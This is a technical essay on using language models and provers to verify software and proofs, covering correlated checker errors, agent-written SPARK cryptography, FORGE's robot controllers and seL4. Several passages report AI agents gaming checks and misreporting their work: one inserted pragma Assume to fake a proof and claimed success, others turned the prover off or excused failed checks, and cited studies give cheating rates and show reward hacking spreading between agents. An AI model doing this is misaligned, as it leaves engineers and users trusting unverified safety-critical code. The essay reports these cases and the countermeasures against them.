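The first few passes are well worth having, but after five, almost all the remaining wrong proofs are ones the checker will never catch. Making the checker more careful, so that m falls from 0.3 to 0.1, then lowers the total only from 5.2% to 5.0%, while halving s lowers it to 2.7%.

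Real errors vary in how easily a checker can detect them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of fooling the checker. The wrong answers that survive early passes are the most likely to survive later ones, so each pass removes a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers than the one before. In Han's example, half the answers start out wrong, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five passes, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the verdicts were independent. These results come from calculations and synthetic data, not measurements of a working system. Han also shows that if the checker keeps rejecting sound answers, extra passes can eventually make the accepted set worse.

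Engineers could estimate s by running the checker many times on each of a set of known errors and counting the errors it accepts every time. If it caught each of n errors at least once, they could claim with 95% confidence that s is below about 3/n. Showing that s is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 errors. The errors would have to be ones the generator makes in normal use, because models correct planted errors much more easily.

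### Errors that programs and models share

Adding a different checker lowers the limit only if it can detect errors that the first one cannot. The classic evidence that people working independently may make the same errors is a 27-version experiment from 1986, which Butler and Finelli cite. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

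Of the 27 programs, six never failed in a million further tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

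Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and did not mean that voting among versions never works. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents in place of students. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous if they lie nearly in a line, even though a small circle would contain them.

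Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. But at least one group in 20 still had about 419 failures, because a majority of its programs shared an error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

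Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. This suggests that better models may not make a panel more diverse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

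The value of a panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation φ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could not exceed about 2.6. All nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on about 29 of those. A rule that sent every disagreement to a person would therefore have created 681 reviews and still missed those 29 errors. Some may be cases where the sentences are ambiguous and the human majority is debatable, so the panel might look better on questions with clear answers.

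Using models from different companies helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) combined four checkers with unrelated blind spots and rejected an answer if any checker flagged it, which reduced the remaining error rate from 25% to 14%. That improvement depends on the blind spots being unrelated, which is rarely the case for language models.

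### From competition problems to engineering

A competition problem states everything the solver may assume, and the solver can treat it all as true. The assumptions in an engineering calculation are often measurements, which can be wrong. For the pressure vessel whose safety valve must open at 2.6 bar, an engineer might correctly calculate the valve's size from the vessel's strength and the expected flow of gas. If the vessel has corroded since someone recorded its strength, the calculation is still valid but the vessel may burst. Rereading the calculation 64 times would not reveal the corrosion, but measuring the vessel's wall might.

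Such errors fall under s in the formula, and they add up quickly. If a design depends on 20 measured values, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%.

Requirements can be wrong too. Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems solved a version that Erdős did not intend. Aletheia had usually chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on the database's website. In some cases, the website had miscopied the problem or left something out. One problem was an accurate copy of a flawed statement in a paper by Erdős. Engineers face the same three difficulties when a requirement relies on a convention, passes through several documents or was wrong from the start. Stricter checking can also block valid proofs. A verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level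 Verification* (2026) failed in three attempts to approve one of Aletheia's, partly because the problem left an assumption unstated.

Much of DeepSeek's method could still be useful to engineers. A trained verifier could look for missing cases, inconsistent units and steps that do not follow, and a meta-verifier could remove false alarms before engineers review the results. DeepSeek's scoring rules give no credit for citing a result unless the proof also proves it. An engineering version could reject any load or material strength that comes without a test record, though it could not check whether the record was accurate. Building such a verifier would also require engineers to score many calculations and reports, and engineering has no obvious equivalent of a public archive of competition problems.

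A prover such as Lean would catch errors in the reasoning that the verifier misses. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the result that developed from Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 1051, so that result no longer depends on a language model's judgment. In Myers and Asher (2026), an online discussion among Lean users, Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate Aletheia's 137 flawed answers from its 63 technically correct ones. They would help much less in identifying the 13 that answered the intended question, because a prover accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

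## Security software written by AI agents and checked by a prover

Provers are better suited to software than to most research mathematics, because engineers can attach a specification to the code and have a program check the code against it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents did nearly all of this work, including writing the specifications.

Philipp works at secunet, a German IT security company. The agents wrote programs that encrypt data, set up secure network connections and issue certificates. They used SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that engineers choose for high-integrity systems. Its prover, GNATprove, generated and proved 49,280 proof obligations for these programs, but some of the software was still wrong.

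### A loop with four checks

The agent starts from a published standard or a description in plain language. It writes tests first, then a contract (a precondition and a postcondition) for each part of the program, and then the code. To help the prover, it adds annotations such as loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass through a loop. It then runs the tests and GNATprove.

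If an obligation fails, the agent has to work out why. The code may have a bug, a contract may be missing, an invariant may be too weak, or the proof may be too hard for the prover. The agent tries simple repairs first, such as giving a variable a narrower range, before it gives the prover more time.

Philipp ranks the loop's four checks from strongest to weakest:

1. GNATprove proves that the code meets its contracts.
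2. Known-answer tests compare the program's output, byte for byte, with published results for particular inputs.
3. Interoperability tests connect the program to one that other people wrote, such as OpenSSH, to see whether the two can communicate.
4. Timing checks look for signs that a program's running time depends on secret data. Philipp had to build these specially.

A human supervisor set the overall architecture, chose among the agent's proposals and reviewed its specifications. The supervisor also watched for cheating and decided when the tools' feedback had stopped being useful, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. The agent therefore wrote most of the specifications that the prover checked its code against.

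Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. Both worked from a "skill", a file of advice on writing provable SPARK that the agent updated after each project. Such advice can help a lot. In the forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a hobbyist reports that a small Qwen model failed all 26 exercises even with feedback from the prover, each time because it had not initialized an array. With a short description of the right technique, it solved 25, although a single good prompt was enough for 19 of them.

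GNATprove's automatic solvers found no proof for a few obligations and gave no other feedback. One obligation concerned the position of bytes in ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys, and another concerned a rearrangement of bits in the AES cipher. The agent proved these in Isabelle, an interactive prover that checks each step and so gives feedback on a partial proof. Philipp also briefly asked the agent to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem, but gave up because no check could measure the agent's progress.

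### What the proofs cover

For most of the collection, GNATprove proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their type, reads outside an array, or variables used before they have a value. These guarantees are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but a program can satisfy them and still compute the wrong result.

Functional correctness is the stronger property that the code computes the function in its specification. To prove it, the agent writes a "ghost model", a simple mathematical version of the function that exists only for the proof. For example, X25519, a function for agreeing on keys, does arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The numbers are too long for a processor to handle at once, so the program splits them up and carries digits between the pieces. The ghost model treats each number as a single integer, and the proof shows that the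 program and the model always give the same result.

| Part of the collection | Lines of code | Proof obligations | Obligations per 1,000 lines | What GNATprove established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | 1,050 | Right function for the hash functions, AES and X25519; otherwise no run-time errors |
| IKEv2 (VPN connections) | 6,700 | 2,039 | 300 | No run-time errors |
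| TLS 1.3 (secure web connections) and a messaging client | 15,000 | 3,496 | 230 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | 160 | Right function for reading certificates and web requests; no run-time errors in the signing code |
| SSH (remote login) | 3,800 | 1,190 | 310 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | 1,800 | 5,039 | 2,800 | Right function |
| Total | 77,700 | 49,280 | 630 | |

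People wrote the hash map and its contracts, so the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. The hash map has the least code but the second-largest number of obligations, because a full functional proof requires far more obligations. So the total is a poor measure of how much Philipp proved.

The post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and the network protocols have no proof that they compute the right function. A TLS client that never checked a server's certificate could still be free of run-time errors, so proving that it has none would not reveal the omission. An ordinary interoperability test would not reveal it either, because the client would connect to every honest server.

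Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying comparable software by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, using FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, while supervising the agent's version took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Philipp lowers this to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and building the skill file.

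Both versions of FrodoKEM were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so the ratio may not apply to proofs of functional correctness. It also compares only hours, so it doesn't measure how many defects remain in the code. Still, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Even a much smaller saving would make proof affordable for projects that now rely on testing.

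The work also goes well beyond what models could do shortly before. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) had a model annotate existing code and completed the proofs for 50.7% of their benchmark programs.

### An encoder that was right for one size

FrodoKEM comes in three sizes, for messages of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Its Encode routine spreads the message over 64 numbers, with 2, 3 or 4 bits in each, depending on the size. The agent's routine always used 2 bits, so at the largest size the 64 numbers could hold only half the message.

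Using too few bits doesn't make a program read outside an array or overflow a number, so there was no run-time error for GNATprove to find. The known-answer tests for the smallest size passed too, because 2 is the right number for that size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the defect.

A contract could have caught the error by requiring each number to hold the next B bits of the message, where B is the value the standard gives for that size. A simpler contract requiring that decoding an encoded message return the original would also have worked, because no decoder can recover bits that the encoder left out. The agents did prove a similar round-trip property for one signature scheme, namely that the program accepts a signature it has just made with a new key.

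However, an agent that wrongly believes B is always 2 may write that into the contract:

- Standard: each number holds B bits, where B is 2, 3 or 4.
- Contract: each number holds 2 bits.
- Code: puts 2 bits in each number.

The code meets the contract, so the proof is correct, but the software is wrong at two of the three sizes. Philipp presents the encoder as an example of this. FrodoKEM's proof covered only run-time errors, however, so the contract probably didn't include the number of bits at all.

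Software that specialists have verified can also have mistakes in its specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and one of these was a wrong constant for a decompression step in ML-KEM.

### Two fields in the wrong order

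SSH derives several keys for each connection. Its standard, RFC 4253, defines each key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. K is a secret that the two computers share, H is a hash of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that differs from key to key. The agent's program instead computed

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The joined data has the same length either way, so the swap causes no run-time error. The opening handshake with OpenSSH also worked, because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The error appeared when the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly.

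A round-trip property would not have helped here, because the agent's own client and server would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. The contract needed to state the formula itself, with the fields in the standard's order, but an agent that had misread the standard could easily have copied its mistake into the contract.

Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read, alongside the usual text and test results. The swapped fields would then cause a proof obligation to fail. Philipp also wants to add a protocol verifier such as Tamarin, which can check whether an attacker could learn a secret or impersonate someone. This would cover a different kind of error from the swap, which made the program incompatible with others but not necessarily insecure.

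### Timing leaks

A program can compute the right result and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. Philipp describes no specific leak in the agents' code, but a simple example is a program that compares a guess with a 16-byte secret one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so a proof of functional correctness succeeds, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the secret byte by byte, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

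An ordinary contract relates the inputs and outputs of one run, so it cannot rule out leaks of secret data through branches or memory addresses. The specification has to compare two runs and require that, if they differ only in secret data, they take the same branches and use the same memory addresses.

Philipp checked for timing leaks with two tools instead of a proof. TIMECOP flags branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets, and dudect measures running times and looks for statistical differences. Both can miss leaks in code that the tests do not run. Philipp reports timing checks for AES, the elliptic-curve functions, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but not for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme.

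Control software also has timing requirements. The pressure vessel's safety valve must open within 2 seconds, but a proof that the program will signal it to open does not show how soon it will send the signal.

### Where the other checks get their answers

Other people wrote the known-answer tests and OpenSSH from their own reading of the standards, which is why these checks caught errors. The agent's own tests are less reliable, since an agent can make the same wrong assumption in a program and in its tests. Philipp did not audit those tests separately.

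Philipp suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently and comparing the results. This would probably help, but less than comparing an agent's program with an established one, because agents tend to make the same errors, as Ron and colleagues found.

Most industrial control programs have no equivalent of OpenSSH, since there is usually no independent implementation of the same specification to compare them with. Nobody publishes test results for one particular plant's cooling system either, so engineers depend more on reading the contracts carefully. They also have to examine whatever the proof doesn't cover, which in Philipp's collection includes the source of random numbers, the code that handles network sockets, the compiler and the processor.

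### Passing the check without doing the work

In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some of the obligations. It used `pragma Assume`, an instruction that makes GNATprove treat a statement as true without proof, and reported success. The cooling-valve program with the typing error shows the effect:

```
if x > 110 then y := 100 else y := x;
pragma Assume (y <= 100);
```

The second line removes the obligation that GNATprove could not prove. The proof now succeeds, but a request of 105 still sends 105 to the valve.

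Human review caught the trick, and Philipp added a rule against it to the skill file. The agent then began switching the prover off for parts of the code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Some code, such as socket handling, needs that setting, so Philipp did not ban it and relies instead on the written rules and human review.

The test program in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* rejects any submission that uses either trick or for which GNATprove generated no checks. A larger project could let people approve a list of exceptions and have a program reject any others. A weakened contract is harder to detect because no keyword marks it.

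Newer models may cheat less, but the rates still vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

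The rate of cheating in proof work could be higher or lower, because these scenarios are not a sample of it. But even a small rate adds up over a long project. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one cheat is 55% at a rate of 0.8%, and 98% at 4.1%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that, for this reason, developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

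Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Philipp's skill file carries advice from one project to the next, so it could also carry over a bad workaround. People should review changes to such a file as carefully as changes to the code.

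Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Old proofs and a drone service

Agents can also maintain proofs that people wrote. A new version of a prover may fail to prove correct code that an older version accepted. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) had an agent repair seven-year-old SPARK proofs about copying data in memory. The agent needed about an hour and a few high-level hints to do work that Ochem expected to take several days by hand. It then simplified the proofs so that GNATprove could complete them with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

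Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. The task was also favourable, because the code was already correct and came with specifications and many of the intermediate steps. The agent did not have to decide what the program should do.

AdaCore has also published a less successful case, *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026). An agent took part of a US Air Force research system for coordinating drones and translated it from C++ into about a thousand lines of SPARK. The code compiled and ran, but the agent proved very little when it tried to show that the code was free of run-time errors. Instead, it filled the code with annotations that excused the failed checks.

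An AdaCore product manager then worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks. The agent had copied general-purpose number types from the C++, so the prover had to allow for impossibly large values. Replacing them with realistic ranges made the proof possible. They also had to assume a more precise bound on the sine function than SPARK provides, which they justified in a comment but did not prove. Later, given a first draft of a skill file, the agent completed the proof automatically.

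The biggest obstacle was that the original program had bugs. It could calculate that a drone's sensor covered a nearly infinite or negative width of ground, because it did not properly handle a sensor pointing away from the ground. The agent had copied this bug into SPARK. Its tests checked the new program against the C++ original, so a faithful copy of the bug would pass. The bug was found because GNATprove could not prove the copied code free of run-time errors.

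## Safety controllers for an underwater vehicle and two robots

AdaCore's agent had to translate the drone service into SPARK before a prover could check it. Many engineering teams would rather stay with a common language that their staff already know and their tools support. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that lets a language model write Java and then converts the code into mathematical models that three provers can check. If a prover finds a fault, FORGE turns the prover's message into instructions for the next draft. The developers tried FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, a chemical-detecting robot and an underwater vehicle.

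### The vehicle's safety governor

The underwater vehicle weighs less than 200 kg and does inspection and light maintenance work. Its safety governor, the Last Response Engine, sits between the operator and the autopilot and has four modes:

- In operator control, it passes the operator's commands to the autopilot unchanged.
- In main operating mode, it sets a speed of 1 m/s.
- In high caution mode, it lowers the speed to 0.1 m/s because an obstacle is near.
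- In collision avoidance mode, it steers away from an obstacle that the vehicle might hit.

FORGE's version of the governor has 51 requirements and 13 transitions between modes. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) gives ten requirements for an earlier version. One of these, R4, lets the governor move from operator control to main operating mode only if the operator asks for it and the vehicle is moving slower than 0.1 m/s. The vehicle must also be more than 300 mm from any static obstacle, more than 7,500 mm from any moving one, and outside every exclusion zone. R10 forbids deadlock, a state in which the governor can do nothing further.

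### From Java to three provers

In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the Java in stages, starting with the overall structure and ending with the code that switches modes. FORGE allows only a few code patterns, because its conversion programs recognize modes and transitions by the code's structure. For example, the model has to put all mode switching in one two-level if-else block and cannot use lambda expressions. Safety engineers already accept similar restrictions, such as the MISRA rules for C.

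FORGE runs simple checks first. It compiles the code, looks for requirements with no code attached, and enforces the pattern rules. It then extracts the controller's modes and transitions and writes a separate formal description for each prover.

| Prover | What it checks | Faults that only it catches | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Each transition against a contract | A transition that can end in the wrong mode | Tie the transition to a particular event |
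| FDR4 | Every sequence of steps in a finite version of the controller | A mode that accepts no event, or an endless cycle of internal steps | Add a transition or a triggering event |
| Isabelle | Rules that must hold in every state, and whether every state has a next step | A broken rule, or a mode with no operation defined | Correct the update, or add an idle step |

FDR4 and Isabelle both check for deadlock but define it differently. The chemical detector had a final mode with no code in it. Dafny had no transition to check there, and FDR4 accepted the mode. Isabelle could not prove the case `st = Final`, in which the controller was in the final mode and no operation applied. FORGE prompted the model to add an idle step that runs on each clock tick, and the proof then succeeded.

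The same repair would satisfy R10 for the underwater vehicle. However, a governor that entered collision avoidance and idled there forever would also be free of deadlock, so R10 is of little use without other requirements.

The governor that FDR4 checked was also simplified. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that FDR4 cannot check the governor directly because some of its parameters are real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. FORGE's developers gave the variables small finite ranges, such as 0 to 1 for those that act as switches.

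### One requirement from English to repair

Requirement R6 lists several situations in which the governor must move from main operating mode to high caution. One is that the vehicle is within a set distance of a static obstacle. R9 requires the governor to enter collision avoidance from any mode except operator control if an obstacle has an unsafe trajectory. For main operating mode, a model might write code like this simplified example:

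```
if (unsafeTrajectory)          mode = COLLISION_AVOIDANCE;
else if (nearStaticObstacle)   mode = HIGH_CAUTION;
```

FORGE gives such a transition a contract stating that if its condition holds, the new mode is the intended one. For the move to high caution, Dafny has to prove

```
nearStaticObstacle ==> mode == HIGH_CAUTION
```

where the arrow means "implies". This is false when both conditions hold, because the code then chooses collision avoidance. Dafny reports a postcondition that it cannot prove. FORGE traces the report to the line of Java and the requirement behind it, and its correction prompt tells the model to tie the transition to a distinguishing event. The next draft might be:

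```
if (event is CollisionWarning && unsafeTrajectory)    mode = COLLISION_AVOIDANCE;
else if (event is ObstacleNear && nearStaticObstacle) mode = HIGH_CAUTION;
```

The obligation now covers only steps triggered by an `ObstacleNear` event. Each step handles one event, so the two transitions no longer compete and the proof succeeds. Dafny reported this kind of conflict, in which a higher-priority branch breaks another transition's contract, more often than any other contract failure.

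In this example, the failed proof reveals a gap in the requirements. R6 and R9 require different modes in the same situation, and neither sets a priority. In the repaired code, the order of events determines the mode. A vehicle that is near a wall and also on course to hit something might slow down first and steer away only when a `CollisionWarning` event arrives. An engineer might prefer to give R9 priority and add an exception to R6. But in an automated run, FORGE sends the correction straight to the model, so nobody has to make that decision.

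### What "fully verified" covers

FORGE generates its proof obligations from the Java, not from the requirements. If the model wrote 750 mm where R4 specifies 7,500 mm, the contract for that transition would also contain 750 mm, and Dafny would prove it. The coverage check would find code attached to R4, but it cannot determine whether that code is correct. The governor could then accelerate the vehicle to 1 m/s with a moving obstacle less than a metre away.

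Philipp's agents wrote their contracts from a published standard, which gave them a second chance to read it correctly. FORGE's contracts don't provide that second chance, and they are better for detecting transitions that conflict with each other than transitions that conflict with the requirements.

Foster and colleagues also list a requirement that the governor finish executing in less than 50 milliseconds. FORGE's proofs do not show that the Java code would meet it.

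A more basic flaw in FORGE's first templates was that they produced obligations that amounted to "true", which the provers passed without proving anything. The developers strengthened the templates and added an audit that rejects the two emptiest forms, though an obligation that is weak but not empty can still pass.

### Results with and without the provers' feedback

The developers ran three experiments on each controller. In the single-pass runs, the model wrote the code once with no feedback. In the full loop, it received every failure and tried again. In the third experiment, it received results from the compiler and the other early checks but not from the provers, and stopped once the visible checks passed.

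| | Ground robot | Underwater governor | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Single-pass runs fully verified | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Where single-pass runs first failed | Dafny (10) | Dafny (7), other checks (3) | Compiler (10) |
| Full-loop runs fully verified | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Drafts needed in the full loop | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
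| Runs without prover feedback fully verified | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Provers that rejected the final code in those runs | Dafny (5), FDR4 (4) | Dafny (5) | Isabelle (5), FDR4 (3), Dafny (1) |

The 30 failed single-pass runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. All ten programs for the chemical detector failed to compile, which any programmer would notice at once. All ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, so their failures do not show that the robot would have behaved wrongly. The runs for the underwater governor are more informative because nine of the ten programs compiled, and Dafny rejected every program that reached it.

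The third experiment is a better test of what the provers add. All 15 programs passed the early checks but failed at least one proof. Dafny alone rejected six of them and Isabelle alone rejected two, so removing either prover would have let some of these programs pass as verified. FDR4 never rejected a program that the other two had accepted.

None of the experiments compared the provers with a model reviewing its own code, so they do not show how many of these faults a careful self-review would have found. The experiments also measured success by the provers' verdicts, so a controller with the wrong distance in R4 would have counted as fully verified.

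All 15 runs succeeded, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 18%. All the runs used the same language model and the same three controllers. Still, 12 of the 15 runs needed only two drafts, and no repair broke a check that had already passed. Checking took between 1.6 and 14.6 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing. In the slow runs, Isabelle searched for a proof of a faulty draft until it nearly ran out of time. Once the model had fixed the fault, the same proof took seconds.

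### When the extracted model differs from the code

The provers work on descriptions extracted from the Java code, so a proof applies to the program only if the extraction is faithful. If the extraction dropped a condition from a transition, the transition would seem to be available more often than it is, and Isabelle could prove the extracted controller free of deadlock even though the real one can deadlock.

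Having three provers gives little protection against this. All three use the same program to read the Java, and FDR4 and Isabelle also share the step that builds the state machine. The conversion code is part of the trusted base and is about 9,700 lines long, nearly 16 times the length of the governor it helps to check. FORGE's tests confirm that the conversion gives the same output every time, but not that the output means the same as the Java. FORGE's developers therefore offer the proofs as evidence for an engineer to review.

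FORGE's developers could have avoided extracting a state machine from Java by having the model write the state machine directly in RoboChart and a program generate C code from it. They chose Java partly because public repositories hold hundreds of millions of Java files but only a few hundred RoboChart files. The code generator would also have had to be trusted, since a mistake in it would put a fault into the finished controller. With FORGE, a conversion mistake can make a proof worthless but doesn't change the Java.

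Another approach makes it easier for people to check whether a formal model matches the code. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes work by Jha and colleagues in which a language model writes C code, a formal model of the code, and a map linking parts of the code to parts of the model. An engineer can use the map to look for differences, though this would be slow for a large program.

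### Turning plain requirements into formal ones

FORGE needs its developers to supply a list of requirements for each system. So does RADIANT, a related system that generates several linked models of the underwater vehicle. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the requirements by hand, the only manual step. They break complex requirements into single statements, capitalize general concepts and put particular instances in quotation marks, because these conventions make the generated models markedly more accurate. In a study with six participants, RADIANT cut development time by a factor of 10 to 15. Dividing the work among several agents reliably produced more valid syntax, but whether it also made the meaning more accurate depended on the language model.

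Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 studies published from 2022 to April 2026 and likewise found that language models were generally good at writing and repairing formal notation but had trouble making it express the intended meaning. Many of the studies therefore send counterexamples back to the model or ask a person to check the result.

Counterexamples cannot reveal that a language model misinterpreted a requirement. In one study, a language model wrote both the formal model of a plan and the property that the plan had to satisfy, so one misinterpretation could affect both. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Farrell and colleagues, tests a tool called SpecVerify on nine systems from Lockheed Martin. SpecVerify uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate plain-language requirements into a form that a verifier can check. A pass means only that the system meets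 the requirement as Claude translated it.

Specialists make translation errors too. R4 requires a speed below 0.1 m/s, but the matching transition in Foster and colleagues' state machine also accepts exactly 0.1. R6 applies above 0.1 m/s, but one of its transitions also accepts exactly 0.1. The differences are small, although the governor sets the speed to 0.1 m/s in high caution mode. Isabelle proved that this state machine never deadlocks, and neither difference affects that proof. People had entered the link between R4 and its transition as a claim in the safety argument.

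A model that translated 99% of requirements correctly would have only a 60% chance of getting all 51 right, if its errors were independent. A reviewer has to find the few wrong translations among many that look equally good. It may help to check what each formal statement allows in specific situations, such as when a vehicle is moving at exactly 0.1 m/s.

### From robots to a fusion reactor

FORGE's three controllers are small, event-driven robotics programs from the research community that uses RoboChart. The developers suggest testing FORGE on a pacemaker, a steam boiler and a mine pump to see whether the loop also works for medical and industrial control software. FORGE does not yet support systems that combine discrete modes with continuous physical behaviour, which are common in industrial plants.

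A more ambitious example comes from DIII-D, a fusion laboratory in San Diego. The laboratory said Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, had rebuilt part of the laboratory's reactor-control software in four hours, CNA reported in October 2026. Aristotle worked from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes the work as an exercise in converting and verifying code.

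Harmonic's *Aristotle* outlines how the system of the same name checks C programs. A conventional compiler, which uses no AI, translates the program into Lean. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step. Engineers can write the properties to be proved themselves, or describe them in English and let Aristotle write the theorems. Harmonic's claim that a result never depends on the AI being right is true of the proofs, but not of theorems that Aristotle writes from an English description.

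CNA's report does not specify which properties Aristotle proved about the DIII-D software, who chose them, or whether the new code has controlled a plasma. Timing would be one important property. According to *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (2025), the control algorithms run one after another within a fixed cycle. If they overrun it, the system's behaviour becomes undefined and errors can spread to other algorithms. Engineers would therefore also need an upper limit on the new code's running time on the laboratory's processors.

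## Proofs about deployed code: the seL4 kernel and Signal's encryption library

Aristotle rebuilt the fusion laboratory's control code in four hours. The best-known proof about working software, which covers an operating-system kernel called seL4, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write long proofs with far less work. In 2026, Google DeepMind took four weeks to produce a proof about the encryption library behind Signal, a messaging app. That proof covers the compiled program as well as its design.

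### A kernel proved by hand

An operating system's kernel decides which programs may use which parts of the memory. It has full control of the machine, so one bug in it can defeat every protection that depends on it. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with only the most essential functions. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code, and that its proof in Isabelle has roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. The proof took 20 person-years, so each person verified about two lines of C per working day.

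The main theorem is that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The abstract specification defines the effect of each request to the kernel. Below it, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and below that is the C code. The proof shows that every behaviour at one level is also possible at the level above:

C code ⊆ executable specification ⊆ abstract specification

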